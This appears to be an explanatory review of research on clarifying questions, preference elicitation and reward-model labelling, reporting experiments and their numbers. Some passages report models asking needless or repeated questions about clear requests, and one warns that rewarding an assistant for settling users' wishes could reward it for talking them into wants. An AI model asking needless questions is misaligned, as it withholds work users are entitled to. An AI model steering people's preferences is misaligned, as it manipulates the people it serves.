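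But the same threshold had very different effects on different models. In a simulated household, GPT-5.1 asked about roughly 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked about roughly 93% of the incomplete requests, but only 59% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. When the threshold was raised to 0.75, DeepSeek asked about 98% of the incomplete requests and asked far fewer needless questions, but GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the incomplete requests. On a shopping site with the original threshold, GPT-5.1 asked about roughly a tenth of the incomplete requests, and most of the requests it asked about were complete.

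A model needs to ask relevant questions as well as ask them at the right time. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty and Clarification Requests*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's description of one of three coloured grids and had them pick the grid. They measured confidence by how often five sampled answers agreed. GPT-5-mini averaged 99% confidence and 91% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 91% and 77%. When told to ask if uncertain, GPT-5-mini asked mostly about grids it had found difficult. Qwen asked in 24% of rounds, but when it asked depended little on difficulty, and only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. After a person answered them, Qwen's confidence on those rounds rose from 87% to 90%, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 74%.

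### Training a model to set its own threshold

Developers can also train a model to judge when to ask, so that it doesn't have to compute the formula in every conversation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, did this by putting a price on questions. Their assistant could guess, list answers to several readings, or ask one question first. Its prompt stated a price α for each question and β for each word of the final answer, and its reward was

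accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. A copy of the original model, Gemma 2 9B, played a user who knew the intended reading. The researchers generated many conversations per request at different prices, found the sequence of moves with the best average reward across all the readings, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. Averaging across readings kept lucky guesses from counting as good decisions.

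Before training, forcing the model to ask a clarifying question first raised its accuracy on ambiguous questions about financial documents from 52.3 to 62.7, so asking would be worthwhile if the penalty for it were below about 10 points. On ambiguous trivia, accuracy rose only from 14.3 to 16.3, probably because the model often didn't know the answer under any interpretation of the question.

After training, the assistant asked clarifying questions about 55% of the time on trivia when there was no penalty for asking, and 18% when each question carried a 20-point penalty. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. On the ambiguous financial questions, it earned an average reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always guessing. Training also improved the wording of the assistant's answers, which accounted for part of the gain.

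Stating the penalties in a prompt worked less well than training. As the penalty for questions rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, going from 34% to 22%. Gemini 3 Flash was also more accurate on ambiguous trivia than the trained Gemma (30.6 against 19.9), but its reward was much lower because it listed several answers so often. That ranking by reward depends heavily on the size of the penalties. At the highest word penalty, a response loses 50 points for ten words, and few users would mind ten words that much. Google has since released stronger models.

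Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded questions for what they revealed. They trained a small model to watch an agent handle customer-service tasks and step in with questions for a simulated user. Its reward was the change in the log-probability it gave to the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal:

(1/*L*) × [log P(goal | conversation with question and answer) − log P(goal | conversation without them)],

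where *L* is the length of the goal. Asking nothing scores exactly zero. An irrelevant exchange can make the true goal look less likely and score below zero, so the model has a reason to stay silent even though questions have no explicit price.

Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, at 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. Allowing more questions raised success at first, but it then levelled off or fell. In a separate test with one agent, the researchers replaced the information reward with a language model's rating of each question's quality. Success dropped from 17.8% to 13.2%, below the 15.4% the agent achieved without questions. This suggests that a question a rater scores highly may do little for the task.

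The gains were small, and so were the tests. The improvement was 5.4 points on 50 airline tasks and 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks, or about two or three extra successes in each set per agent. In the one-agent test, the agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when it was given the user's full intention from the start, so its own limits meant that questions could help only a little.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to create training examples. Five language models answer the same request, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. If *p* is each group's share of the answers, the disagreement is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when all five agree. The request counts as unclear if the entropy reaches 0.45. With natural logarithms, one dissenting answer out of five already gives 0.50, so in effect any disagreement is enough. Because models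 can disagree about a clear request or agree on a wrong reading of a vague one, another model judges whether the request is complete, and a further model settles conflicts between that judgment and the entropy result.

To choose what to ask, the system writes three candidate questions, simulates an answer to each, and has the five models respond again. It keeps the question that most reduces their disagreement. An 8-billion-parameter model is then trained on about 10,000 such examples, so the system needs only one model and one pass when in use.

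The model trained with CLAIM decided correctly whether to ask 81.9%, 87.0% and 65.2% of the time on three test sets. An earlier method, ClariLM, scored 81.3%, 89.7% and 64.2% with about 120,000 training examples. The scores are similar, so CLAIM's main advantage is cheaper training data. Choosing questions by how much they reduce disagreement mattered more than this comparison suggests. Before the final stage of training, the model asked about the right missing detail 55% of the time on one test set when questions were chosen this way, and 43% when they were not. Entropy alone was a poor signal for when to ask, with 48.6% accuracy on the hardest set.

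CLAIM's scores measure agreement with labels in a dataset, so they don't show whether the questions led to better results. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) offers a stricter test for planning problems whose best solution can be calculated, in which a solver computes whether each question was worth asking. CLAIM's fixed threshold also doesn't account for stakes, so it would treat a restaurant that requires a deposit the same as one that doesn't.

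### Answering several readings or stating an assumption

An assistant that can't tell which reading of a request is right may be able to answer more than one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list the possible readings of a request with an answer to each. Asked for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Training rewarded the model for the share of valid answers it covered when a request was ambiguous, and for leaving out unnecessary alternatives when the request was clear.

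The model found every valid answer for 74% of ambiguous database requests and 61% of ambiguous questions about a passage of text. It scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers, compared with 75.1 for an earlier system that asked clarifying questions. But that system used a different underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing answers. The model also listed multiple answers to clear requests. When a question about a passage had only one meaning, just 41% of the answers it listed were correct.

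In Berant and colleagues' tests, forcing untrained Gemma to list several answers raised accuracy on ambiguous financial questions by only 2.4 points, compared with 10.4 for asking a clarifying question. Listing seems to work best when a few readings cover nearly all the possibilities, each answer is short, and the user can quickly recognise the right one. Saparina and Lapata limited their model to five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. Listing is also limited to options the assistant can safely offer together. For example, it can show a user two restaurants, but it can't book both if each keeps a deposit.

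Instead of asking a trivial question, the assistant can act on the likeliest reading and state what it assumed, as OpenAI's rules for its models suggest (reproduced in *SpecEval*, 2025). Suppose the assistant books the likelier Italian restaurant, with no deposit at stake, and tells the user which one. If the user always notices a mistake and correcting it reduces the value of the result by 2, the expected value is 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and asking first is better only if it reduces the value by less than 0.6. If the user misses half the mistakes, the expected value falls to 8.2, and asking is better if it reduces the value by less than 1.8. If the restaurant takes a deposit, correcting the booking afterward doesn't recover the money.

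Stated assumptions are also a poor warning of errors when there are many of them. The engineering agent mentioned an assumption in its notes on five of six wrong specifications, but also on 19 of 41 correct ones. An engineer who checked every specification with such a note would have reviewed 24 to find the five wrong ones.

### When a command needs no question

An incomplete request does not always warrant a question. Someone who asks for "any table on Friday" may find every table equally good, in which case asking which one they want has zero value under the formula. A question is also worth little when one reading is very likely and a mistake is easy to undo, or when the user does not know any better than the assistant which option would suit them.

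Asking for clarification of a clear request can make the result worse. When Berant and colleagues forced untrained Gemma to ask before answering unambiguous questions, accuracy fell from 35.6 to 31.9 on trivia and from 71.5 to 68.9 on financial documents. Those losses don't include the time users spend replying. Their trained assistant still asked for clarification on about 26% of the unambiguous trivia questions and 21% of the financial ones.

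## Interviewing people to learn what they want

The questions discussed so far each served a single request. *Preference elicitation* is any way of finding out what a person wants by questioning them or observing their choices, and what it reveals can apply to many requests. For example, a program that picks a reader's articles every morning can't ask about each one, but it can interview the reader once and use the answers from then on.

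In such an interview, the program asks a question, updates its record of the person's preferences after the reply, and uses that record to choose the next question. The record may be just the transcript, or it may be a set of numbers for how much the person cares about each feature of an article. When the interview ends, the program predicts what the person would choose in cases they haven't discussed. To test the interview, researchers have the person judge new cases and check how well the predictions match.

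### A five-minute interview against a written prompt

Many later studies build on an experiment in which Li and colleagues compared interviews with written instructions. They call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed each participant for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. People disagree about all three, so GPT-4 could not have learned the right answers in training. One version of the interviewer asked open-ended questions, and another asked yes-or-no questions. A third invented test cases, such as an article about fusion cuisine, and asked the participant to judge each one.

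Other participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences, which is in effect a detailed command. For articles only, two more groups labelled real news stories as interesting or not. One group saw random stories, and the other saw stories taken in turn from 15 clusters for variety. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 in each group, and the researchers preregistered the experiments and analyses.

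The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put 0.8 on "yes", it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure added up the improvement in this score over the five minutes, so faster learning gave a higher total.

Interviews improved on GPT-4's unaided guesses in all three subjects, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with invented test cases. Interviews did better than written prompts in seven of ten comparisons on the main measure, and in six of ten on the final predictions alone. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts on every subject, but for the question about stealing bread, the groups were too small to rule out chance. For articles, interviews also did significantly better than labelling stories. The gains were smaller and noisier on a measure that doesn't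 account for how confident the predictions were.

Participants generally found answering the interview questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when the questions needed only a yes or no.

Written prompts fell short partly because people overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average, but lowered it to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information. That may be noise, but some participants had stated rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

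This is strong evidence that a short interview can work better than a short command for predicting preferences that vary from person to person. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because no group wrote a prompt and then answered questions about it, as users do when an assistant asks for a detail missing from their request. All the participants were English speakers in the United States.

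### Choosing the most informative question

GATE simply instructed GPT-4 to ask whatever would reveal the most. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, replaced that instruction with a calculation. Their system, OPEN, picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, a quantity that *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. If θ stands for the person's preferences, H for entropy and *y* for a possible answer, the gain is

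H(θ) − Σ P(*y*) × H(θ | *y*),

which is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it. Suppose a program thinks a reader equally likely to prefer science or politics. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. A question that settles the matter gains the whole bit, while a question whose answer points the right way only 80% of the time gains about 0.28 bits.

Like the certainty-based rule that worked badly for single tasks, this measure ignores how the program will use the answer. That is easier to defend in an interview, because the program hasn't yet received the articles it will have to choose between.

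OPEN first has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by likely importance. It then generates many imaginary readers, each with a weight for every feature, varying the weights most for the features ranked highest. Each question compares two options with two features each, which allows 990 comparisons. The program calculates the expected gain of each comparison, and GPT-4 turns the best one into ordinary language with an example article for each option. After the real reader chooses, the program favours the imaginary readers who would probably have chosen the same way and generates new ones like them. It then uses their weights to predict which of two unseen articles the real reader would prefer, with the same formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices.

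About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 *New York Times* pairs. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of any alternative. Its statistical model and GPT-4's wording both helped. The statistical model learned less from the answers when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, and predictions were worse when GPT-4 made them from OPEN's own transcripts. People who had to interpret raw lists of features without GPT-4's wording also did much worse.

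However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons. A free-form answer can reveal things the interviewer never thought to ask about, but OPEN's statistical model can't process one. OPEN's lead therefore came largely from keeping careful track of simple answers.

The participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. Handa and colleagues take this as a warning about written specifications. The rankings did poorly partly because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next, and OPEN's predictions also became less accurate when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking. The experiment shows how to ask better questions, but it had no group that wrote a prompt, so it doesn't test whether asking works better than commanding.

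These calculations have to run during the conversation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) avoids this by training a language model in advance to copy a program that chooses questions to maximise information gain. The skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training, so a developer might need to repeat the training for each new kind of interview.

### Broad questions and vague words

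A good interviewer also has to ask questions in a sensible order. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to ask broad questions before specific ones. They took written profiles of film fans and had a larger model order the facts from general to specific and write a question that would reveal each one. They then deleted the facts one at a time, most specific first, and trained the small model at each stage to produce the question that would recover the fact just deleted. In use, the model started with an empty profile and asked first about genre and decade, then about directors, and finally about details such as humour and special effects.

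After the AI system asked a simulated fan up to ten questions, the researchers compared the profile it reconstructed with the original. The overlap in wording, measured by ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. The experiment didn't test whether the reconstructed profiles led to recommendations of films people enjoy. The original profiles were also tidy lists that a language model had written from people's film ratings, and the simulated fan could look up every answer. Real film fans may find questions like "What kind of visual style do you like?" much harder to answer.

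People can give vague answers even when they know what they want. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studies *soft attributes*, descriptions such as "original" or "well argued" that people can reasonably interpret in several ways. In a preliminary study with 62 people, when some participants rated a description of a school essay as softer, others tended to give it more distinct interpretations (rank correlation 0.73). Clarification usually made a description seem less soft, but introducing a new aspect or contradicting an earlier statement made it seem softer again.

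The AttriFy system has a language model write ten ways of measuring an attribute and scores how much they differ in meaning. If they differ a lot, it asks the user another question. Otherwise it writes a small program to measure the attribute in every essay, which the user can accept, reject or refine. Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chatbot that proposed programs at every step. Their ratings of how well they could express what they meant did not differ significantly between the two. Twelve preferred AttriFy and 16 preferred the chatbot, but 20 of those 28 chose whichever they had used second.

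More conversation also didn't reliably make the descriptions more precise. Between one answer and the next, AttriFy's softness score rose in 85 cases and fell in 89. One participant began with "strong reasoning" and then asked for empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and good integration of findings. The score rose from 39 to 62 because each sensible requirement added new choices about how to measure it. The resulting programs were also often crude, so even a user who had explained "original" perfectly might not have received a program that measured it. In a check on 200 essays, 63% of the programs relied on fixed word lists, and 38% gave more than half the essays a score of zero.

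### Choosing which comparisons to show raters

Developers also have to choose which questions to ask when they train a reward model. Each question asks a rater to compare two replies, and a good rater's time is expensive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may need an expert's careful judgment. In *active learning*, developers choose the comparisons they expect to teach the model most, instead of picking them at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that developers can choose which raters to ask, too.

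In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of ordinary RLHF on 200,000. This tenfold saving doesn't come only from better-chosen comparisons, because they also made other changes, including updating the models as labels arrived. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving once their method has a million labels.

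Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, isolated the choice of pair. For each prompt, they collected replies from 30 language models and selected two for labelling. A group of small neural networks estimated each reply's reward *r* and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. One method, InfoMax, chose the pair whose winner was most uncertain. Another, DeltaUCB, chose the replies A and B with the largest value of

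(*r*(A) + *k*σ(A)) − (*r*(B) − *k*σ(B)),

where *k* sets how much the uncertainty counts. This favours pairs in which one reply could plausibly be much better than the other. The researchers then used each set of labels to fine-tune a model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
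|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain winner (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model's reply over a small model's, with no labelling | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a model learns more from two answers that clearly differ in quality than from two similar ones. With their methods, which look for large gaps in quality, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full original dataset. Fine-tuning did slightly better still with no labels, when the researchers assumed that the large model's reply was better. That shortcut produced a poor reward model and did much worse with other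 fine-tuning methods.

A language model supplied all these labels. Human raters can get bored and their moods can change, so the savings might be smaller with them.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of their own replies. Choosing prompts by uncertainty, and then pairs of replies by the expected gap between them, gave no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent occasional collapses in general ability in one small model, Gemma 2B, during safety training. The results may differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues because one model's replies to a prompt tend to resemble each other, while 30 different models offer more variety to choose from. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and their labels came from reward models and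 language models too.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used both artificial and human labels for simulated control tasks. Its active method, which selects the questions to ask, matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks when an artificial rater always preferred the higher-scoring behaviour. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, no active method beat choosing questions at random, probably because people wanted different things and the methods assumed a single set of preferences.

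### When people don't know what they want yet

Raters can compare two finished replies without having to describe what they like, and users sometimes need the same help. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the draft wrong without knowing why. The user suggests "maybe a unique tone", but can't answer when the assistant asks what kind. The user then finds an emotional version too much and a restrained one too distant, and realises only after seeing both that the essay should reveal something personal while holding the emotion back.

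Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that discovers what it wants during the conversation. The simulator starts from a finished piece of writing or a drawing and arranges its features in a tree, from broad ("includes an animal") to specific ("includes a cat"). The user can mention only the wishes it has already discovered. It discovers a more specific wish when the assistant shows an example that fits or asks about that exact possibility, and it can also discover one after a series of near misses. For example, a poem about a cat may lead the user to discover that it wants a cat, but asking "What type of pet?" won't. The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to one point for a long reply.

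The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with this reward. In creative writing, Qwen3 originally uncovered 35.2% of the wishes that separated better models from worse ones. It uncovered 39.0% when prompted to help users explore, and 45.2% after training. The trained version's final drafts satisfied 33.7% of the detailed wishes, compared with 30.8% for the prompted version. In technical writing, the trained Llama did no better than the original.

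Ordinary clarifying questions sometimes lowered performance. When instructed to help users explore, Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score for drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. CollabLLM, the Microsoft method that scores a reply by how the conversation ends, also did slightly worse than the original Llama on all three kinds of task. But the simulator is designed to make open questions fail, so these results don't show how many real users would struggle to answer them.

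A test with 75 people gives only mild support. Each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3. With the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the trained version's lead over the original is one person. Its users were also happier with their final text and tended to finish sooner. Some thought it had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options "overwhelming" or complained that it cut an idea they had asked it to adjust. Users of the original liked that it carried out commands reliably, but found its writing generic and its revisions minor.

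In training, the simulated user's tree is fixed before the conversation begins, so the assistant can only uncover wishes that are already there. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may start with no direction at all, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Rewarding the assistant for getting such people to settle on something specific would also reward it for talking them into it, and this problem could never show up with simulated users whose wishes are fixed.

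### Answers made up on the spot

That worry applies to all human feedback. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't record a preference the rater already had. The paper draws on two older findings. Political surveys in the 1960s showed that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and give unrelated answers when asked again months later. Psychologists later showed that people construct many preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when an option is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", although the two mean the same thing.

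Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two collections of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical wording and judged that 57% reflected no real opinion, 32% a preference constructed on the spot, and 9% a mistake such as careless reading. These percentages apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent.

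In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

These inconsistencies don't average out. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make harmful requests look more acceptable. But part of the 13-point gap may exist simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the most inconsistent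 raters would produce a better model.

The objection applies to commands as well as questions. Someone who has never thought about email formats can make up a rule in a written prompt as easily as in an interview, as the participant who insisted on ".com or co.uk" seems to have done. Assistants that obey also learned from raters what a good reply looks like, so unstable ratings affect them too. Testing an interview also relies on more answers from the same people. When GATE predicts someone's choices well, two sets of that person's answers agree, which is evidence that their preferences are stable for one session, but not that they last for months.

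Questions can steer people by choosing the topic and often by offering a set of options, whereas people who write a command decide for themselves what to mention. Several participants noticed this. One in Handa and colleagues' study felt that GPT-4 had its own "agenda" when it asked open-ended questions. A user of AttriFy complained that it "kept pulling me back to facts and structure", which was not how that person recognised honest writing.

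It is less clear whether such pressure changes people's later choices. Li and colleagues compared the final judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written prompts, and saw no difference in how many said yes to each test case. That is reassuring about ordinary interviews, but the groups were small, and comparing totals would miss people whom the questions had pushed in opposite directions. Nobody in the experiment was trying to lead the participants, either. The PluriHarms ratings show that wording alone can change some people's ratings a lot, so an interviewer with a reason to prefer one answer could probably often get it.

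Interviewers can also check whether an answer is reliable by repeating a question in different words, or by testing a stated rule on an awkward case, as GATE did with invented email addresses. A single command doesn't allow this check. Letting people say that they don't care also helps. Surveys get very different results when they add a "don't know" option, according to research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite. Yet OPEN made its readers choose between two articles every time, and counted the choice as evidence of what a reader liked even when neither article interested them.

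## Training a model to ask

GATE instructed GPT-4 to ask questions, without further training. A developer can also train a model to ask good questions by default. All the methods below use a user simulator to continue the conversation after the model asks a question. They differ mainly in how they turn the rest of the conversation into a training signal.

### Three methods from 2024

The 2024 experiments mostly used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that developers have long since replaced. The scores are outdated, but later methods reuse the experiments' ideas.

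*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) scored a conversation by how much easier it made an ideal answer to predict. It paired everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, with short descriptions of invented people, making 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 was given both the request and the description and wrote an ideal answer for that person. The model in training, Mistral 7B, was given only the request and asked questions of a larger model, Mixtral, which played the person.

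For each combination, the researchers ran ten conversations and kept the one with the highest value of

log P(ideal answer | request, conversation),

where P is the probability that the original Mistral gives to the wording of the ideal answer. If the person is a vegetarian who wants a pasta recipe, a conversation that brings out the diet raises this probability, and small talk about the kitchen doesn't. The researchers then trained Mistral to imitate its own questions from the conversations they had kept, and repeated the process.

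After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Both versions had questioned the user first, so this figure doesn't show whether asking works better than answering immediately. Better questions explain only a small part of the improvement, most of which seems to have come from making better use of what the user said. When the original model wrote its answers from the trained model's conversations, those answers beat its usual ones at most 57% of the time, and the advantage disappeared after a third round.

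Training Mistral on questions alone made it keep asking and lose the ability to answer. Adding GPT-4's ideal answers to the training made it invent facts about the user, because those answers contained personal details that had never come up in the conversation. The successful version learned from its own answers instead.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi scored a reply by how many different people it would serve. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, each with a list of acceptable answers. A question about "football", for example, can mean two different sports. For a query with *k* possible answers, they simulated *k* users who each wanted one of them. The score of a reply was

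(number of users who end up with the answer they wanted) / *k*.

Suppose a query has four readings, each meant by a different user. A direct answer that fits one reading scores 0.25. A clarifying question that leads three of the four users to the right answer scores 0.75, so it becomes the preferred response in a DPO training pair. If the scores tie, the direct answer is preferred because it saves the user a turn.

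The researchers used this set-up to test what a model learns from ratings of single replies. They ranked the same candidate questions in two ways, once with their own score and once with Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the wanted answers it found.

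| Version of Llama 3 8B | Model's turns | Queries with one answer | Ambiguous queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.248 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation | 2 | 0.376 | 0.265 | 0.315 |
| Always asks, then DPO with single-reply ratings | 2 | 0.362 | 0.267 | 0.309 |
| Always asks, then DPO with future outcomes | 2 | 0.429 | 0.317 | 0.365 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with future outcomes | 1.57 | 0.352 | 0.251 | 0.291 |

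Outcome labels clearly improved the model's questions, but single-reply ratings did not. With the older Llama 2, single-reply ratings helped a little (from 0.259 to 0.283), so they seem to be a weak guide to good questions rather than a harmful one. Both judges ranked questions against other questions, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly single-reply ratings favour an answer over a question.

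The version that could choose when to answer directly did only slightly better than chance. Its decisions were correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a version that answered the same share of queries directly but picked them at random.

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) worked on training a model to choose between asking and answering. Their method, ACT, starts from conversations with each turn labeled by whether the assistant should ask or answer. For every good reply, another model writes a bad one that does the opposite. In one example, a user wants a company's total liabilities, and the table covers two years. The good reply is to ask which year, and the bad one is to give the 2019 figure.

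ACT then trains with DPO, which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))]).

Here *w* is the winning reply and *l* the losing one, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes *w* more likely relative to *l*, with a larger adjustment when the model currently favours *l*. The model learns little from a losing reply it would never have written, so ACT has it write its own reply at each step. If the model asks when it should answer, or the reverse, its reply becomes the loser. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the whole exchange becomes the winner or the loser depending on whether the final answer is correct.

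A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on only 50 conversations about financial tables scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing correctly between asking and answering. Training it to imitate the same conversations gave 69.0. Ordinary DPO, which treated a larger model's reply as better than a smaller model's, gave 59.4. Without the simulated continuation, ACT chose almost as well (81.4) but answered worse after its own questions (50.1 against 57.2). The model therefore learned when to ask from the contrast between asking and answering, and the simulation taught it to use the replies.

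ACT's advantage was largest when data was scarce. On requests for database queries, it got the right result 43.6% of the time after training on 50 conversations, compared with 21.9% for imitation. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%. Imitation reached 63.1% with 14,000 conversations. ACT also relies on correct labels for which requests need a question. Chen and colleagues warn that noisy labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

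### Rewarding the conversation as a whole

All three methods had a correct or ideal answer to aim for. Writing an essay with someone has no single right answer, and the user's time matters as well as the text. Microsoft's CollabLLM, from early 2025, put both into one reward for a conversation:

(success at the task) − min(λ × length, 1) + (engagement).

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for it, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A reply's score is the average of this reward over the simulated continuations. Simulating about two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

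In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user requested. Another asks which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A language model that rated only the replies themselves for helpfulness scored the code higher, although it was wrong for this user. The score that accounted for later turns in the conversation was much higher for the question.

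CollabLLM started from Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. The trained model solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same Llama model instructed to ask questions, and 13.0% of programming problems, compared with 11.0%. Its documents were also slightly closer to the simulated users' target articles. Its gains in "interactivity" were much larger but are less informative, because training had rewarded something very similar.

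The test with people is more persuasive. On Amazon's crowdworking site, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original Llama, the instructed Llama or CollabLLM. Of those using CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those using the original. CollabLLM users also took about 10% less time than users of the original. People using the instructed Llama took the longest, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

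This is one of the few trials in which people used either a model trained to ask or one that mostly carried out requests. The results favour the model trained to ask, but training also changed how long its replies were and how many suggestions they contained, so the questions may not fully explain the result. Some people liked the original model because it did what they said.

### Rewarding each missing detail

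A score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the model's questions helped. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, therefore reward each question separately. They take an ordinary exam question with a known answer, have a language model remove important details or make them vague, and keep a checklist of what is missing. For example, a question about chest pain might omit the patient's age and medical history. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, simulates the user, checks off the items on the list and assigns the rewards.

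| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Asks about every item at once | +1 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

The researchers used these rewards to train Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. On AskBench, a test they built in the same way, its accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. In 67.9% of cases, it obtained everything on the checklist before answering, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, did so in only 12.4% of cases but was still right 56.7% of the time. A capable model can evidently answer many questions correctly with partial information, at least in exam questions.

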